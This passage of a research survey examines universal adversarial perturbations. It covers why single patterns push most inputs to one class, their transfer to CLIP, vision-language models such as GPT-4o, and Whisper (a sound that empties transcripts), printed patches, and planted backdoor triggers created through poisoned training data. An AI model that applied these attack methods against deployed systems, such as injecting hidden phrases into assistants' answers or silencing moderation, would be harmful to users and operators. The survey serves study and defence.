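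Jetley and colleagues also argue that networks use these same directions to classify ordinary images correctly, so suppressing them reduces accuracy. This resembles the idea of non-robust features, but it seems to conflict with the retraining experiments of Park and colleagues, in which a new network learned very little from universal patterns. The two findings can both hold, because a network may depend on many such directions together, while one universal pattern contains only a few of the cues that they carry.

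Jetley and colleagues found directions for every class because they chose a class first and then looked for its directions. Their work explains how a pattern can favour one class over all others, but not why a search with no target class produces a pattern that favours "brain coral".

### Proofs that training produces universal perturbations

The geometric results start from a network that already has shared directions. Two papers prove that ordinary training creates them, although only for small, simplified networks. Both study networks with two layers that separate two classes:

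N(x) = Σ_j v_j max(0, w_j · x + b_j)

Each term is one hidden neuron, with input weights w_j, a bias b_j and an output weight v_j. The sign of N(x) gives the class.

The proofs rely on a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky about gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, further training makes the weights grow without limit. The ratios between the weights converge to those of a point that satisfies the first-order conditions (which any optimum must meet) for making the weights as small as possible while keeping y_i N(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example x_i with label y_i = ±1.

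*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows with an example why small weights can be a problem. The example has d training inputs of length √d, all at right angles to one another, with half in each class. A network can classify them by giving each input its own neuron, with a negative bias that keeps the neuron off for all the other inputs. Changing the answer for an input then takes a perturbation of length at least √d/2, which is 194 when d is 150,528. A second network, with input weights half as large and no biases, gives the same answers on the training data. However, each of its neurons is on the verge of switching on for all the other inputs, and a perturbation of length 2.8 can switch on all the neurons of the opposite class at once.

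Their theorem covers every solution of the first-order conditions. Subtracting a single vector z from any positive training example, or adding it to any negative one, reverses the network's answer. This vector is proportional to the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones. If each class contains at least a fraction c of the m examples, the length of z is at most on the order of √(d/(c²m)). The proof holds for any number of neurons and any starting weights, as long as training fits all the examples. The direction of z depends only on the training data, so the same direction works for every network of this kind trained on that data.

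Vardi and colleagues describe z as universal "up to sign". With the sign fixed, it is a dominant pattern. In the example, the short perturbation changes the output from 1 to −1 for positive inputs and from −1 to −3 for negative inputs, and the perturbation alone gives −2. The network puts all of them in the negative class, although its answer changes for only half of the inputs. The steps of the general proof imply the same, because subtracting z never increases the activity of a neuron with a positive output weight and never reduces the activity of a neuron with a negative output weight. The negative examples therefore stay negative while the positive ones become negative, and the network also puts −z alone in the negative class.

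The assumptions are strong. The training examples must all have the same length and be nearly at right angles to one another, and there must be fewer of them than input dimensions. Photographs meet neither of the first two conditions. In experiments on random data with far more examples than dimensions, Vardi and colleagues found that the vector still worked on almost all training examples. However, they trained until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, much further than anyone trains a real image classifier.

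*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes two of the limits. Its result covers new test examples as well as training examples, and the training set can be much larger than the number of dimensions. But the data must fall into k clusters, each belonging to one of the two classes, with cluster centres of length √d that are nearly at right angles to each other. The trained network then classifies almost all new examples correctly, but a perturbation of order √(d/(c²k)), where c is now the smaller class's share of the clusters, still reverses its answers, again up to sign.

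A robust network with one neuron per cluster exists for the same data, and changing its answer takes a perturbation longer than √d/8. The trained network, by contrast, is sensitive to the directions of all k clusters, whichever cluster the input comes from. A perturbation can therefore move the input slightly in every cluster's direction, and the small effects add up, much as they do for the sign pattern in the linear example. The perturbation needed to change the trained network's answer gets smaller as the number of clusters grows.

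Frei and colleagues note that under their assumptions a single flat boundary could separate the two classes. They conjecture that the result also holds when there are too many clusters for such a boundary to exist. Neither proof covers convolutional layers, networks with many layers or 1,000 classes. The two-class setting also has no favoured class, since z and −z send all inputs to opposite classes.

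### Why particular classes win

In the most direct study of the winning classes, Vadillo and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to sort short recordings into 12 classes: ten spoken commands such as "left" and "stop", plus "silence" and "unknown". The network classified 85.5% of test recordings correctly. They then adapted the search of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which doesn't target a particular class, and ran it ten times.

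The dominant class was "left", "unknown" or both in nine of the ten runs, and "up" in the other. Vadillo and colleagues counted only the recordings that a pattern fooled, which were 38% of all recordings on average and 46% at most. Even when 94% of the fooled recordings went to one class, they were therefore less than half of all recordings. This preference for certain classes is clear, but much weaker than the dominance of the iguana texture.

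Next they prevented the search from moving towards "left". "Unknown" became the most frequent class in nine of ten runs. When they excluded both classes, the most frequent class was "up" in seven runs, "right" in two and "go" in one. The average fooling rate fell only from 38% to 34%. The next easiest class takes over, so dominance evidently doesn't depend on one exceptional class.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had guessed that dominant classes fill large regions of the input space. To test this, Vadillo and colleagues classified 1,000,000 random inputs, with every value drawn evenly from the full allowed range. The network put all of them in "silence", which was never a dominant class, so the other 11 classes together almost certainly fill less than 0.001% of the space. This rules out the guess for this network if "large" refers to the whole input space, and it agrees with the earlier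 finding that random noise hardly ever produced "brain coral" on VGG16. But "left" could still fill much of the space close to real recordings, because the random inputs are loud static with a typical length of 73, while the patterns have a length of at most 0.1.

Vadillo and colleagues proposed sensitivity instead, meaning that a class dominates if the network responds especially strongly to the patterns it associates with that class. They first noted that three quantities rose together during a search, with average correlations of 0.79 to 0.91: the fooling rate, the share of fooled recordings in the dominant class, and the network's confidence when it received the pattern alone. This is weak evidence, because any quantities that increase during a search will be correlated.

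For a better test, Vadillo and colleagues built patterns without using any recordings. They adjusted each pattern only to make the network assign the pattern itself to a chosen class with high confidence, making 100 patterns for each class. When they added these patterns to recordings, between 83% and 96% of the fooled recordings went to the pattern's own class. But the patterns fooled few recordings, on average from 17% for "yes" to 33% for "left". A pattern that the network recognises on its own thus pulls recordings toward its class, though often not far enough to change the prediction.

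The order of the classes in this test is more informative than the rates. The highest fooling rates were for "left" (32.6%), "unknown" (30.3%) and "up" (25.5%), and these classes became dominant in that order when the researchers excluded the ones that had dominated before them. "Stop" came fourth with 25.1% but never dominated. Still, the fooling rates of patterns built without recordings largely predicted which classes would dominate in a search that used recordings, so the hypothesis is more than a restatement of the result.

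In VGG16, too, the class that wins without a target is also the easiest to target, at least among the 11 of its 1,000 classes that were tested. In *FG-UAP*, Ye, Cheng and Huang ran the 2020 method of Zhang and colleagues with each of these 11 classes as the target. The targeted success rate was 91.4% for "brain coral", the class that wins without a target, and between 24% and 82% for the ten others.

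Vadillo and colleagues also connected the dominant classes to boundary geometry. They found a shared subspace in the frequency-based features that the network computes from sound waves, but not in the raw waves themselves. Random vectors from the subspace's first 100 directions fooled about 48% of recordings, compared with 17% for a similar subspace built from random noise. Of the first 50 directions, 84% sent more than half of the fooled recordings to "left" or "unknown", compared with 32% for noise. The shared directions therefore lead mainly to the dominant classes, which the theorems on boundaries don't establish. However, the researchers changed the frequency features directly, and some of these changes may not correspond to any sound within the size limit.

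None of this explains where the extra sensitivity comes from. The training data are a plausible source, because the same classes tend to be vulnerable in different networks. Gupta and colleagues found that their patterns for VGG16 fooled it on fewer than 20% of the photographs in each of 77 ImageNet classes and on more than 80% in each of 37 others. A class's fooling rate differed by only 11 percentage points, on average, between VGG16 and ResNet-18. These rates measure how easily photographs leave a class, not how strongly the class attracts others, but a class's vulnerability clearly isn't an accident of one training run.

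### Neural collapse

Ye, Cheng and Huang express neural collapse, the bunching of last-layer features by class late in training, through the within-class covariance,

Σ_W = average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

where h is the list of last-layer features of an image in class c, μ_c is the average of these lists over the class, and the outer average runs over all images and classes. Neural collapse means that Σ_W approaches zero.

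According to *FG-UAP*, the basic reason universal perturbations exist is that the network removes most of the differences between images of the same class, so a perturbation that fools one of these images should fool most of the others. The method therefore attacks the last-layer features. Its high fooling rates fit this argument, as does its success with a single search photograph per class.

This argument has gaps. Neural collapse makes the features of images in the same class similar, but a dominant pattern has to work across classes, such as cats and buses, whose features an accurate network keeps apart. Even within a class, similar features for two photographs don't guarantee similar features once the pattern is added, because the network computes the new features from the altered pixels, and its earlier layers may process the two photographs differently. Collapse also isn't necessary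 for dominance in general, since the linear classifier at the start of this section has dominant patterns but no hidden features that could collapse. It may still help produce dominance in deep networks.

Ye, Cheng and Huang also measured collapse before and after adding the pattern, using

Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Here Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages around the overall average, † marks the pseudo-inverse (which stands in for division), and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them. Two equally common classes with averages of 0 and 10 and a standard deviation of 1 would score 1/25, or 0.04. Lower values mean stronger collapse. The value fell when they added the pattern, and they concluded that the pattern strengthens the collapse by gathering photographs in a new direction.

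Grouping the altered photographs by predicted class biases the comparison toward this conclusion. The network predicts the class from these same features, so photographs with the same prediction will tend to have similar features whatever the pattern does. Very small groups also understate the spread, and a group with one photograph has none. VGG19 classifies 93.45% of the 50,000 photographs as "brain coral", which leaves about 3,300 for the other 999 classes, or three to four each on average. Grouping the photographs by their original classes would show more directly whether cats and buses end up with the same features.

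Neural collapse is therefore a condition in which dominance occurs, but the evidence doesn't show that it causes dominance. Neural collapse also doesn't explain why one class attracts more photographs than another. To test for causation, researchers could save copies of one network at several points late in training and run the same search on each. If collapse causes dominance, the dominance ratio should rise as Σ_W shrinks, even after accuracy has stopped improving.

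### Where the predictions differ

The other accounts overlap. Summed weights, shared boundaries and the two-layer proofs all describe many small effects that a single direction can collect. They differ in what should happen when someone subtracts a dominant pattern instead of adding it:

| Account | Effect of subtracting the pattern | Class that should win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summed weights | Pushes inputs out of the class | The class with the largest weights |
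| Curved boundaries | Can push inputs into the same class | A class whose boundary bends sharply along shared directions |
| Two-layer proofs | Sends inputs to the other class | Either of the two |

The frog stripes worked with both signs, as the curvature account predicts. But Jetley and colleagues had selected the stripes for their curvature, so this result doesn't show what patterns from an ordinary search would do. The speech study also tested both signs, but only on its shared directions, which come from perturbations made for single recordings rather than from a universal search. A fairer test would be to subtract the iguana texture from the 10,000 test photographs and count the iguana predictions.

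Image size should also matter. If pixels are independent, the ratio of the pattern's contribution to the photograph's grows with the square root of the number of inputs. With the same perturbation limit, this ratio is about 61 for a 224 by 224 image but only 9 for a 32 by 32 image, so dominance should be much harder to achieve on small images. Correlated pixels weaken this prediction, because enlarging a photograph adds inputs without adding much independent detail. The result of Frei and colleagues depends instead on the number of clusters, so a smaller pattern should be enough to dominate a network trained on more varied data, even if the image size stays the same.

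The two-layer proofs are also consistent with "brain coral" recurring on VGG16, VGG19 and GoogLeNet, because in those proofs the direction depends on the training data, not on the particular network. But the training data can't be the whole cause, because a single network's dominant class also changes with the photographs used in the search.

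## Tests on new tasks, other networks and deployed systems

Most of the experiments described so far tested a pattern on the same network and classes used to compute it. An attacker may instead face a system that sorts pictures into other classes, one that runs on another network, or one whose inner workings are secret. Researchers have tested fixed patterns in all of these situations, but many counted only errors, which don't show whether the pattern still determines the prediction.

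### The same backbone on a new task

Ye and colleagues adapted their VGG19, trained on ImageNet, to the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They froze the convolutional layers and retrained only the fully connected layers. The new classifier labeled 87.02% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They then added the original network's dominant pattern to these images.

The new classifier labelled 99.99% of the altered images "frog". The fooling rate was 89.47%, close to the 90% ceiling for ten equally common classes. The other 10.53% of the images kept their class, so the network must have labelled about 10.5% of the unaltered images "frog", and the pattern changed nearly all the other predictions.

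A frozen backbone makes this result likely. The original network is f(x) = H(B(x)), where B is the backbone and H is the final layers. If the pattern d overrides the photograph by the end of the backbone, B(x + d) is close to B(d) for every x. New final layers H′ then receive almost the same features for every photograph, so they will usually return the same class, H′(B(d)), whatever the new task is.

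A pattern can determine the prediction without making the features identical. In the CIFAR-10 test, the cosine loss between the backbone's features for the pattern alone and for the altered images was 0.051, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.949, or an angle of about 18 degrees. If two feature vectors at this angle are equally long, their difference is about a third as long as either one. The images therefore still affected the features, but the new final layers classified nearly all the altered images as "frog".

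CIFAR-10 was probably an easy test. Its ten broad classes include fewer close competitors than the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, where the VGG19 pattern reached 92.93%. Its images are also only 32 by 32 pixels. If Ye and colleagues enlarged them to VGG19's usual input size, they would have been smooth, with little fine detail, and universal patterns override such images most easily.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the pattern can attack any network that uses the same backbone unchanged. They tested only one pattern on one network and one new task, which is weak evidence for such a general claim. The experiment also doesn't cover full fine-tuning, in which engineers retrain the backbone along with the final layers. The argument above then fails because B changes. A short fine-tuning run might preserve much of the pattern's effect, and a long one might remove it. Researchers could test this by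 fine-tuning copies of VGG19 for different lengths of time and adding the same pattern to each copy's inputs.

CLIP, the model that matches images with text, allows a broader test of the frozen case. Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, its text encoder does the same for each class name, and the predicted class is the one whose embedding lies closest to the picture's. Changing the task therefore takes only a new list of names. *X-Transfer Attacks* gives the most frequent predictions of one CLIP encoder for pictures from seven collections, all altered with untargeted universal patterns:

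| Collection | Number of classes | Most frequent prediction | Share of images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | Ray | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Ship | 87.6% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | Snow or ice warning | 76.0% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 397 | Cheese factory | 30.7% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | Jay | 18.0% |
| Food-101 | 101 | Cheese plate | 16.7% |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | Bentley Arnage sedan | 9.8% |

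These shares are upper limits on the dominance ratio, because the table doesn't include the encoder's output for the pattern alone. They vary greatly, and the number of classes can't be the main reason, since CIFAR-100 and Food-101 have almost the same number. Image size may matter more, because CIFAR-100 images are tiny, like those in CIFAR-10.

The food results suggest another reason. After "cheese plate", the most frequent predictions were "grilled cheese sandwich" (14.6%) and "cheesecake" (12.4%). The pattern apparently moved many embeddings towards something like cheese, and the remaining information from the photograph determined which cheese dish the network predicted. A coarser list of classes could have given all of these images the same label. The dominance ratio therefore depends on how finely the classes divide the feature space, so the 99.99% on CIFAR-10 can't be assumed to hold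 for other tasks.

### Patterns on other networks

An attacker who can't obtain the target network can compute a pattern on a different one, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2020 with patterns that targeted the class "sea lion". They computed one pattern for each of five networks and tested each pattern on all five. Rows in the table show the network used to compute the pattern, and columns show the network under attack. Each cell gives the fooling rate, rounded to a whole number, followed by the targeted success rate, both in percent.

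| Computed on | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet152 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 90 / 49.61 | 55 / 0.01 | 60 / 0.13 | 59 / 0.09 | 47 / 0.02 |
| GoogLeNet | 53 / 0.02 | 75 / 62.06 | 51 / 0.17 | 49 / 0.14 | 35 / 0.34 |
| VGG16 | 54 / 0.03 | 41 / 0.02 | 94 / 82.90 | 83 / 13.69 | 37 / 0.01 |
| VGG19 | 54 / 0.02 | 40 / 0.02 | 83 / 44.53 | 93 / 75.61 | 35 / 0.01 |
| ResNet152 | 54 / 0.03 | 42 / 0.07 | 55 / 1.63 | 55 / 1.05 | 80 / 70.20 |

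The patterns often fool another network but rarely make it predict "sea lion". Apart from transfers between VGG16 and VGG19, the fooling rate on another network is 35% to 60%, while the targeted success rate is at most 1.63%. Many of the targeted rates are below 0.1%, which is the share of sea lion images in a test set with 1,000 equally common classes.

Control over the predicted class transfers unevenly even between VGG16 and VGG19, which have nearly the same design. The VGG19 pattern makes VGG16 classify 44.53% of images as "sea lion", but the VGG16 pattern does this for only 13.69% of images on VGG19. The fooling rates don't reflect this difference, since they are about 83% in both directions.

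These figures don't fully show whether dominance transfers. A "sea lion" pattern might make another network assign most images to a single class other than sea lion, which a count of sea lion predictions would miss. But the fooling rates limit the dominance ratio to at most about 60% outside the VGG pair.

In *FG-UAP*, Ye and colleagues tested untargeted patterns on six convolutional networks and three vision transformers from the DeiT family. Grouping their results by type of network gives these fooling rates:

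| Computed on | Tested on | Average fooling rate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional network | Another convolutional network | 63.1% | 39.5–95.5% |
| Convolutional network | Transformer | 20.4% | 12.7–32.3% |
| Transformer | Convolutional network | 42.3% | 22.5–56.7% |
| Transformer | Another transformer | 28.7% | 20.5–36.8% |

Patterns transfer better from transformers to convolutional networks than in the opposite direction. Transformers seem harder to fool with a pattern made for a different network, even another transformer, because patterns computed on one transformer also did poorly on the others. The lowest rate, 12.7%, is not far above the 8–10% that Gupta and colleagues measured for random noise on convolutional networks. *X-Transfer Attacks* found the same asymmetry three years later among CLIP encoders.

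Ye and colleagues did not report which classes the transferred patterns produced. Those counts would be useful because the patterns computed for VGG16, VGG19 and GoogLeNet all push predictions towards "brain coral" on their own networks. If the VGG16 pattern also made GoogLeNet classify many images as "brain coral", an untargeted search would have found a class that transfers better than "sea lion" did.

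Patterns transfer better when the search uses more surrogates. *X-Transfer Attacks* tests its patterns, which change each pixel value by at most 12, on nine CLIP encoders that were not used in the search. It measures the loss as a share of the original accuracy, so a drop from 80% to 40% counts as 50%. The average loss over eight image datasets was 48.4% with one surrogate, 69.2% with a pool of 16 and 75.6% with a pool of 64.

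With enough surrogates, an attacker can also choose the answer that an unseen network gives. The researchers chose ten target texts, added each in turn to the list of class names, and counted how often the unseen encoders picked it. With the pool of 64 surrogates, the encoders picked the target text on average 57.2% of the time on ImageNet, 54.5% on Stanford Cars and almost 100% on CIFAR-10. These rates are far above those from 2020, but the encoders under attack were all variants of CLIP, trained like the surrogates to match images with texts. The "road" pattern that *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* made with CLIP worked much less often on ordinary convolutional classifiers.

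### Captions and answers from vision-language models

Many vision-language models combine a public image encoder with a language model. This looks like the frozen-backbone case on a larger scale, since one pattern that controls the encoder could affect every product that uses it. *X-Transfer Attacks* includes two pairs of models, each pair sharing an encoder, although it does not use those encoders to compute the pattern. The table gives the share of each model's original score lost under the strongest untargeted pattern. OK-VQA and VizWiz are sets of questions about pictures.

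| Model | Image encoder | Captions (COCO) | OK-VQA | VizWiz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 53.3% | 28.3% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 29.6% | 31.5% | 40.3% |
| BLIP2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 64.1% | 53.7% | 67.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 28.6% | 17.6% | 4.0% |

Models that share an encoder can be affected differently. On VizWiz, BLIP2 lost two thirds of its accuracy, while MiniGPT-4 lost almost none. Part of the gap may come from image size, because BLIP2 takes images of 364 by 364 pixels and MiniGPT-4 takes 448 by 448. The layers after the encoder probably matter as well, because they can still use what is left of the photograph when a pattern only partly overrides it.

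The scores in this table measure errors. For patterns with a target text, the researchers also compared the models' captions with that text using BLEU-4, which measures shared word sequences and gives identical texts a score of 100. The average scores on COCO were between 11.3 and 17.8. Scores this low mean that most captions did not repeat the target text, although *X-Transfer Attacks* describes the answers as closely matching it. The averages don't show whether a few captions matched exactly or many matched a little.

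Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, counted the two outcomes separately. They made 21 faint patterns, each intended to make a model produce a chosen phrase, such as a web address. They added each pattern to seven pictures, with a limit of 16, and compared 6,615 pairs of answers from four open models. Using a text-comparison program, they found that 66.4% of the answers had changed. Using a language model to judge the answers, they found content related to the target in only 50 (0.756%) and the exact or nearly exact phrase in two.

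The 66.4% is an average across models with very different results. None of the answers changed for BLIP-2, which supplied a third of the pairs, while at least 99% changed for each of the other models.

Faint patterns can disrupt BLIP-2, since one with the smaller limit of 12 removed most of its caption score in *X-Transfer Attacks*. Liu and Lao's result on BLIP-2 is more likely to come from how they made their patterns. They first computed a conspicuous image that carries the attack and then used an existing network to convert it into faint noise. They acknowledge that this conversion partly erases the target, and they list it among the possible reasons for the BLIP-2 result. The low count of target phrases shows that a count of changed answers can greatly overstate an attacker's control. That low count may also come from the conversion, so it doesn't rule out a universal pattern that forces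 a chosen phrase.

The few successes were mostly on screenshots and documents, where a web address or account number would look natural. Seven pictures are weak evidence for this at best. Liu and Lao checked their judge against a second language model, Claude Opus 4.7, which their paper mistakenly calls a human labeller. The two models agreed well on which answers contained target content.

Commercial models are harder targets because attackers can't inspect their weights. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, computed patterns using public encoders and tested them on systems such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Each pattern was meant to make the model describe any picture as if it were a chosen target picture, such as one of a cat. On pictures not used in the search, their method beat the best earlier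 universal attack by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0, so its success rates were at least that high.

This is evidence of control over the subject of an answer, but not its wording. Lu and colleagues also show why the attack needs a universal pattern. An earlier method that tailored the perturbation to one picture relied on details such as local shadows, so the perturbation failed on a new picture.

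*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines a fixed image pattern with a fixed replacement word in the accompanying text. The attack aims to make models pair images with wrong texts, no matter which ones.

### A sound that silences Whisper

The clearest case of a single fixed output outside image classification is in speech recognition. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, writes a transcript piece by piece and stops when it produces an end marker. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) computed a 0.64-second sound that makes Whisper produce this marker first. When they placed the sound before a recording, the transcript was usually empty.

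Raina and colleagues computed a separate sound for each of eight versions of Whisper and tested each one on 2,939 audiobook recordings. Depending on the version, 97.8% to 99.7% of the transcripts were empty, whereas a random sound of the same kind had no effect. On talks, television broadcasts and short recordings from volunteers, 92.4% to 100% of the transcripts were empty.

The sound comes before the speech instead of mixing with it, so it is not strictly a dominant pattern, but the effect is very similar because one short signal determines the output whatever the speaker says.

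The recordings that produced a transcript despite the sound were much longer than average. For the medium-sized multilingual model, they contained about 43 words, compared with 17 for the others. The sound still cut their transcripts to about 25 words, mostly by deleting words rather than replacing them.

Whisper can also translate speech into English, using the same weights. Raina and colleagues tested the sounds on this task without recomputing them. The smallest multilingual model returned nothing for 94.2% to 99.9% of recordings, depending on the language. For the medium-sized model, the rate was 50.7% for German and only 10.5% for French. Sounds that silence the model on one task may therefore be less effective on another, even when the network stays the same. But the language of the recordings also changed, so the new task may not be the only reason for the drop.

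The sounds did not transfer between different sizes of Whisper. Raina and colleagues tried the sound for the smallest model on three larger ones, and the sound for the medium-sized model on three smaller ones, and the success rate was 0% every time. When they searched on several models at once, they found sounds that silenced two models, but never three.

They attribute this to the end marker. The word "boy" has the same sound for every model, but no real sound corresponds to "end of transcript", so each model may associate the marker with a different one. To check, they compared the marker's position among the internal representations of ordinary words across models. For most pairs of English-only models, the marker's position differed much more than the positions of real words did. The explanation is weaker for the multilingual models. By their own threshold, four of the six pairs should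 allow a shared silencing sound, but none of the sounds they transferred between these models worked.

### Visible patches and faint patterns

Adding a faint pattern to a whole image normally requires access to the image file. A patch replaces only a small area of the image, so an attacker can print it and leave it where a camera will see it. In the best-known early example, from 2017, Tom Brown and colleagues at Google printed a colourful sticker that made a classifier label a banana as a toaster when the sticker lay beside it.

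The two kinds of signal obey different constraints. With a faint pattern, the network receives x + d, and no value of d may exceed the limit. With a patch, it receives

m · p + (1 − m) · x

where p is the patch and the mask m is 1 inside it and 0 elsewhere. The values of p can be anything from black to full brightness, but m must cover only a small part of the picture.

A simple linear classifier shows how these constraints compare. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a faint pattern can move each value by 10/255, or about 0.04. A patch replaces the values it covers, which moves each one by about 0.5 on average in the direction the classifier's weights favour. A patch that covers 8% of the image can therefore shift the score about as much as a faint pattern that covers all of it. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, such a patch could be a square with sides of about 63 pixels.

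A printed patch also has to work at different distances and angles and in different light. A faint pattern has to line up with the pixels, although Park and colleagues found that universal patterns tolerate some sideways shifts.

*X-Transfer Attacks* tested the patch and the faint pattern in digital form on the nine unseen CLIP encoders. With the pool of 16 surrogates, the patch removed 49.9% of the original accuracy and the faint pattern 69.2%. With the pool of 64, the patch removed 96.0% and the faint pattern 75.6%. The results from the two pools aren't directly comparable, because the researchers also penalised the size of the patch less when they used more surrogates. The patch from the largest pool may have done better because it covered more of the picture.

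The difference matters most for encoders trained to resist faint perturbations. On two of these, the faint pattern removed 13.4% and 6.6% of the accuracy, but the patch removed about 96% on both, so resistance to one kind of signal is evidently a poor predictor of resistance to the other.

Patches are the more plausible danger for cars and other machines that rely on cameras. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) states that no earlier study had tested universal attacks on driving systems built around vision-language models. It adds that an attacker who puts a patch on a wall or road sign may not know which model an approaching car uses. Such an attacker has to rely on the patch transferring from one network to another, which is when control over the answer is least reliable.

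### What an attacker needs

*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) defines the usual terms for an attacker's access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target network completely, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows neither the weights nor how the network was trained. A digital attack changes the data the network receives, while a physical attack changes objects in front of the camera.

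The experiments above differ in the access they assume and in what they counted:

| Study | Weights the attacker needs | What the study counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ye and colleagues, CIFAR-10 test | The original network, whose backbone the target copies | Images sent to one class |
| Zhang and colleagues | A different network | Changed predictions and one chosen class |
| *X-Transfer Attacks* | Up to 64 public encoders | Lost accuracy and, separately, one chosen text |
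| Liu and Lao | Two to four open models | Changed answers and, separately, one chosen phrase |
| Lu and colleagues | Several public encoders | Answers that match a chosen picture |
| Raina and colleagues | The target itself | Empty transcripts |

All of these attacks are digital, so the pattern also has to remain effective after any processing of the image file before it reaches the network. Rounding to whole pixel values has little effect, because it changes each value by at most half a step, while the pattern can change it by 10 or more. Liu and Lao still added a little random noise during their search so that the attack would work after they saved the image as a PNG, a format that stores pixel values exactly.

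It is less clear whether a pattern still works after rescaling. *X-Transfer Attacks* used patterns of 224 by 224 pixels and enlarged them to fit models with bigger inputs. The BLIP2 results show that an enlarged pattern can still do great damage. But the paper enlarged the pattern before adding it to the image, and an attacker who uploads a finished picture can't control how the system resizes it afterwards.

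Results for exact digital copies of a pattern may not hold for compressed or printed ones. Random errors in the pixel values would mostly cancel out and leave the pattern's contribution nearly intact. But JPEG compression mainly discards fine detail, and printing a picture and photographing it again blurs that detail and shifts the colours. If a pattern's strength comes from its fine texture, both could remove much of that strength.

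The results in this section come from researchers' own experiments, and the attacks they warn about are hypothetical. Liu and Lao describe an assistant that turns an address hidden in a picture into a clickable link, and a software agent that follows instructions from a manipulated banner on a web page. Raina and colleagues suggest that people could use the sound from their Whisper attack to hide hate speech from automatic moderation or to protect private conversations from automatic transcription. This attack is by far the more reliable of the two, but whoever uses it must know which version of Whisper will process the recording and have that version's weights.

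In 2021, Ye and colleagues wrote that dominant patterns posed no imminent threat in the physical world, because their attack was digital and required the network's weights. Needing the target's weights has since become less of an obstacle, at least for attacks on systems with image encoders similar to public ones. An attacker using a faint pattern must still be able to alter the image file.

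## Planted patterns as tests of explanation methods

When a search finds a pattern such as the iguana texture, nobody knows the right explanation of its effect, so proposed explanations can't be checked against it. Researchers therefore plant a pattern themselves, tampering with the training data so that the network learns to predict a chosen class whenever the pattern appears. Such a pattern is called a trigger, and security researchers call the resulting flaw a backdoor or trojan. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can check whether an explanation method identifies it.

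### How to plant a trigger

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in a ResNet50 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. One trigger was a 64-by-64-pixel smiley face, which they pasted at a random place in 1 of every 3,000 training photographs. They changed the labels of those photographs to "bullfrog" and trained the network for two more passes through the data. They varied the colours, added noise and blurred the edges of the face so that the network couldn't rely on a sharp border. After this training, adding the smiley made the network classify 95.8% of test photographs as "bullfrog". Planting all 12 triggers lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.9 percentage points.

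The 12 triggers were of three kinds:

| Kind of trigger | How it enters the training data | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch, such as a smiley | Paste it into photographs and relabel them | 92.0–98.0% |
| Style, such as elephant skin | Redraw whole photographs in that style and relabel them | 82.0–100% |
| Natural object, such as a fork | Relabel photographs that already contain the object | 30.8–42.8% |

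Half of the patches and styles work on any photograph. The others work only on photographs of one class, such as wallets.

Researchers who plant a trigger know which signal they paired with the class, but not which part of that signal the network uses. For example, a network might respond to the smiley's yellow color and ignore its mouth. Casper and colleagues also warn that networks tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, so finding one may be much easier than finding a flaw that arose by accident.

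### One predictive pattern per class

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, ran the same search on networks with and without a planted trigger. For each class, they looked for a small set of pixels that makes the network give that class when someone pastes them into other photographs. The pixels come from a "canvas", usually a photograph of the class that the network classifies correctly with high confidence. As with a patch, a mask m determines which pixels replace those of the other photograph, but here it can select pixels scattered over the whole image. The search adjusts only the mask, to minimise

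−log p_y + α · (average value of m)

where p_y is the probability that the network gives the wanted class and α is about 0.2. The first term rewards masks that produce the class, and the second favours masks that use few pixels. At the end, Zhao and colleagues set the highest mask values to 1 and the rest to 0, so that the pattern covers a fixed share of the image, such as 5%. They recommend repeating the search on five canvases and keeping the best pattern.

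They report a pattern's "predictive power", which is the share of other photographs that move to the class divided by the network's accuracy on real photographs of the class. The averages for ordinary ResNet-50 networks cover all 10 classes of CIFAR-10 and 50 classes of ImageNet:

| Share of the image | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 2% | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 3% | 0.26 | 0.32 |
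| 5% | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Dividing by the network's recognition rate makes some patterns look stronger than they are. The pattern for "chain", covering 10% of the image, has a predictive power of 2.65, but the network recognises only 26% of real chains, so the pattern changes the prediction to "chain" for about 69% of other photographs. Without the division, the patterns covering 5% of the image override about 56% of photographs on CIFAR-10 and roughly half on ImageNet. The iguana texture overrides far more photographs than these patterns do.

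In the ordinary networks, the patterns show rough shapes of the object with some of its colour. On ImageNet, they often show several copies away from the centre. Shapes are expected when the canvas is a photograph of the object, so patterns from a plain white canvas are better evidence. These patterns also contain visible shapes, which can only come from the choice of pixels.

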